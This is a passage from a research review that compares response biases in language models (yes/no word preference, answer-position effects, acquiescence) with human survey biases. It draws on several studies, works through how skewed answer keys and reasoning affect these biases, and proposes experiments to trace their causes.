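| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. The plain and "agree" questions support the English result. For example, Mistral-24B chose "valid" or its equivalent 80% of the time in the neutral version, but answered yes to the plain question only 38% of the time. But the neutral version always named that option first, so part of the drop could come from losing that advantage.

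The answers to the "disagree" question don't support a lean towards "no". Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in the neutral version, but answering "no" means not disagreeing that a clause is valid, which matches the first option. Compared with the first option, "no" was less common than consistency requires in all five models. On the test that survey researchers use (last column), four of the five models said yes too often across the "agree" and "disagree" versions. Overlooking the "dis" in "disagree" can't fully explain this, because Llama-3.3-70B would then have said yes to about 38% of those questions, and it said yes to 92%.

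These results leave the direction uncertain even for one set of questions. Braun also identifies a problem with the earlier study's leading questions. If someone answers "no" to "Wouldn't you agree?", it isn't always clear what they mean.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used logic questions with known answers rather than relying on opinions. In one example, models were told that Savir will probably be at a party and had to say whether it is true that he might be there (yes) or, in another version, whether it is false (no). They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose answer is yes minus accuracy on those whose answer is no, which equals the yes excess when every response is a yes or a no. Bias ranged from +0.84 to −0.66 across the 29 models.

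Model family didn't determine the direction of the bias. Qwen3 models scored +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off or minimised it where they could, so the scores describe quick answers.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models moral dilemmas and asked separately whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. The table shows some results from the three studies on the same scale as the human example.

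| Respondents | Questions | Yes excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American survey sample | Causes of crime | +0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Legal texts | +0.30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Logic | +0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Logic | −0.25 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Logic | −0.66 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | Moral dilemmas | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Moral dilemmas | −0.91 |

The questions differ too much to rank the models. But people consistently show a moderate bias towards agreeing (acquiescence), while models can be strongly biased towards either agreeing or disagreeing.

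### Separating the word, its position and the stance

When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it writes the word "yes", affirms what the question proposed, and often picks the first answer printed in the prompt. Huang separated these by changing them one at a time.

Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" separates word from position. If d₁ is the yes excess with "yes" printed first and d₂ is the yes excess with "no" printed first, then

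$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91 and d₂ was about −0.49. The word effect was therefore −0.70, a strong bias towards "no", and the position effect was −0.21, a weaker bias towards whichever word came last. Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact sizes are less certain.

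Huang separated a preference for particular words from a preference for affirming by replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B, and varying which letter meant which answer and where each appeared. Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no preference for affirming (+0.04). Its apparent tendency to disagree with everything had come from the word "no" and where it appeared in the prompt.

GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its yes excess was close to zero, but when the answers were labelled with neutral letters, it had a preference of +0.42 for affirming the question, whether that meant approving of the action or opposing it. The result held with several other pairs of labels. This preference is the study's closest match to human acquiescence. It is unclear why it didn't appear with ordinary yes/no questions. A bias towards the word "no" might have cancelled it out, or the neutral labels themselves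 might have made the model more likely to affirm.

Human acquiescence may also combine several habits. The model results show only that the combination varies between models and that two models with similar totals can have different biases.

### What a skewed yes/no key would reward

Suppose 60% of the statements in a training set are true, and each prompt asks "Is it true that...?" and lists "yes" before "no". A policy can earn the accuracy reward on 60% of questions by always writing "yes", always picking the first listed answer, or assuming that every statement is true. All three habits receive the same reward on every question.

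Suppose the developer rewrites a random half of the questions as "Is it false that...?", reverses their correct answers and shuffles the printed order of the options. The table compares the reward each habit earns.

| Habit | Original questions | After rewriting and shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always writes "yes" | 60% | 50% |
| Always picks the first printed answer | 60% | 50% |
| Always assumes the statement is true | 60% | 60% |

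The rewriting balances yes and no in the answer key but still leaves more true statements than false ones. A policy can therefore do better than chance, without evaluating any statement, by answering yes to "Is it true?" and no to "Is it false?". Using equal numbers of true and false statements removes that advantage.

If 60% of the statements were false, the original questions would reward "no" instead. A skewed answer key can therefore bias a model toward either answer, and different keys could explain why models differ. But none of these studies traced a model's yes/no bias to its training data, so this is only a possible cause.

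### Bias when the choice is close

People with firm opinions are less likely to change their answers when a question is reworded. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models, using the spread of each model's 50 answers as a measure of uncertainty. They report that seven of the nine models showed no relationship between uncertainty and bias.

The detailed results are more mixed. For Llama-2-70B-chat, greater uncertainty correlated significantly with larger changes on all five biases. For the base Llama-2-7B, the correlation for response order was strongly negative (−0.85).

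The spread of answers is also a poor measure of uncertainty for a model with a letter preference. A model that answers A to everything appears completely certain even if it has no consistent preference about the content. This apparent certainty could hide or reverse the relationship the test was meant to detect.

Huang measured opinion separately, by having each model rate the two courses of action on numerical scales with various wordings. The difference between the ratings gives a stance θ, from −1 to +1, where 0 means the model rates both equally. Huang then modelled the probability of endorsing a course under two opposite forms of a question as

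$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here, m is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and s is how gradually the model's choice changes as its stance changes. A small s means the model switches abruptly between the two courses. The table uses an invented value of 0.2 for both m and s.

| Stance θ | Endorsement, favourable form | Endorsement, unfavourable form | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
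| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 0.8 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The question's form has the same underlying pull in each row, but it matters much less when the model has a firm stance. In the real answers, too, most of the bias appeared on dilemmas where a model rated the two courses of action about equally.

A small average bias can mean that a model resists the wording or that it has firm opinions on the questions tested. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to neutral on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed little word bias, so it seems to resist the wording. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral on only three. In the fitted statistical model, its low score comes from large opposing effects that could rarely change its answers.

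Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern in investment choices. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which meant choosing a different portfolio.

| Type of choice | Same place picked in both orders |
| --- | --- |
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
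| The higher return comes with more risk | 14% |
| The two portfolios are about equally attractive to the model | 42% |

The result in the first row held in all 1,260 comparisons. The last row is harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would pick the same place half the time. The identical portfolios provide better evidence of a position or label preference. Qwen3-14B gave almost all its probability to one label, while Llama-3.1-8B split its probability about 58 to 42 on average.

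In this respect, models resemble people, whose order effects are also strongest when they know little about the options or struggle with the question. The resemblance doesn't require a shared mental process, because any fixed preference added to the evidence for each option will change more answers when the evidence is weak, as in the earlier calculation that combined an answer prior with a content belief.

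### Does more reasoning reduce the bias?

According to satisficing theory, much of the human bias comes from incomplete thinking, so more thorough thinking should reduce it. Experimenters can test this prediction directly in models by comparing immediate answers with answers given after written reasoning.

The prediction mostly holds on MMLU. When Li and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, the accuracy gap between the best and worst answer positions fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They also describe models with a built-in thinking mode as nearly immune to position bias, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to remove.

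The investment choices gave the opposite result. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much listing an option first raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the model would choose it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 0.172 without reasoning to 2.628 with it. If two portfolios were equally attractive, the model would choose the first one 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it.

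Written reasoning also made most of the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, so the raw estimates can't be compared fairly. Dividing each estimate by the model's sensitivity to expected return shows roughly how many percentage points of extra return would have the same effect as being listed first.

| Model | Log-odds, direct | Log-odds, reasoning | Equivalent return, direct | Equivalent return, reasoning |
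| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bias still grew in all four models after this adjustment, but by much less than in the raw figures. Qwen3-8B's change of direction is weak evidence, because its estimate without reasoning also became negative when Buchanan and Foster used a different selection of portfolios. They give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning.

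The difference in task is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement than the models' ages. Some of these models are older than the ones in the MMLU tests, but age can't fully explain the disagreement, because Qwen3-8B was in both studies and its MMLU gap fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points with reasoning. Reasoning about an exam question can uncover evidence for the correct answer, which then outweighs a preference for a position. A choice between more return and less risk has no correct answer, so a model could start with a slight preference for the first portfolio, write reasons in its favour and then follow them. Neither study tested this explanation, and they also measured bias in different ways.

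In the moral dilemmas, reasoning reduced some biases but not others. Sonnet 4.5's yes excess moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the position effect nearly disappeared at the highest reasoning setting, while the word effect remained. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but its yes excess hardly changed, so measuring only the yes excess would have missed the improvement.

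Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management scenarios for six other biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that didn't reason, and bias didn't reliably fall as a model wrote more reasoning. Only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in humans, and most of the other biases tended to run the opposite way. With only five scenarios per bias, the study could have missed moderate effects, and it didn't test option order.

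An instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios tested, although the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

Models may not reason more when asked to. In Kraishan's tests, GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of its responses at the low setting. Researchers who compare only the requested settings could therefore conclude that extra reasoning has no effect when the model didn't do any.

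### How much of satisficing theory applies to models

The prediction about difficulty has the best support. Models are most sensitive to the form of a question when the options are close, and human surveys show a similar pattern. The theory's prediction about ability holds only loosely. Kreutner and colleagues report that when the options were reversed, 50% of responses from Llama-3.3-70B were fully stable, compared with 8% from Llama-3.1-8B and none from Llama-3.2-1B. But Mistral-7B reached 68%, so size alone does not reliably predict stability.

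There is little evidence that models save effort by stopping at the first acceptable option, as people do. A model that answers with a single letter processes the whole list before answering, and for a typical model, choosing A takes as much computation as choosing D. Effort is a more plausible factor when a model reasons first and its training rewards short responses. A developer could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without a length penalty and comparing their position bias.

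Human fatigue doesn't have an obvious equivalent in models either, because most experiments put each question in a fresh prompt. Asking many questions in one conversation might increase the bias, but the longer prompt could cause that without any loss of motivation.

Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes 10% of the time when questions began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 66% of the time when they began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Politeness could explain the difference, because the second wording can sound like an invitation to agree. But that wording is also ambiguous, so the model may have interpreted the question differently. A better test of politeness would keep the question the same and change only who appears to be asking it, such as a professor or a student.

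Reward training is the main possible cause of model response biases that has no counterpart in ordinary surveys. Tjuatja and colleagues' results suggest that training after pretraining can alter these biases. Replacing "allow" with "forbid" shifted the base Llama-2-13B's answers by 55 points in the opposite direction from people's, while the chat version showed no significant shift. The chat version had received both supervised training and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

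The experiment that always put the correct answer at A is more direct evidence, because some models learned from the reward alone to choose A. A similar experiment could test yes/no bias by training two copies of a model on the same subject, one with mostly "yes" answers in the key and the other with mostly "no". The copies should shift in opposite directions if the reward caused the bias, but lean the same way if the cause was politeness or saving effort.
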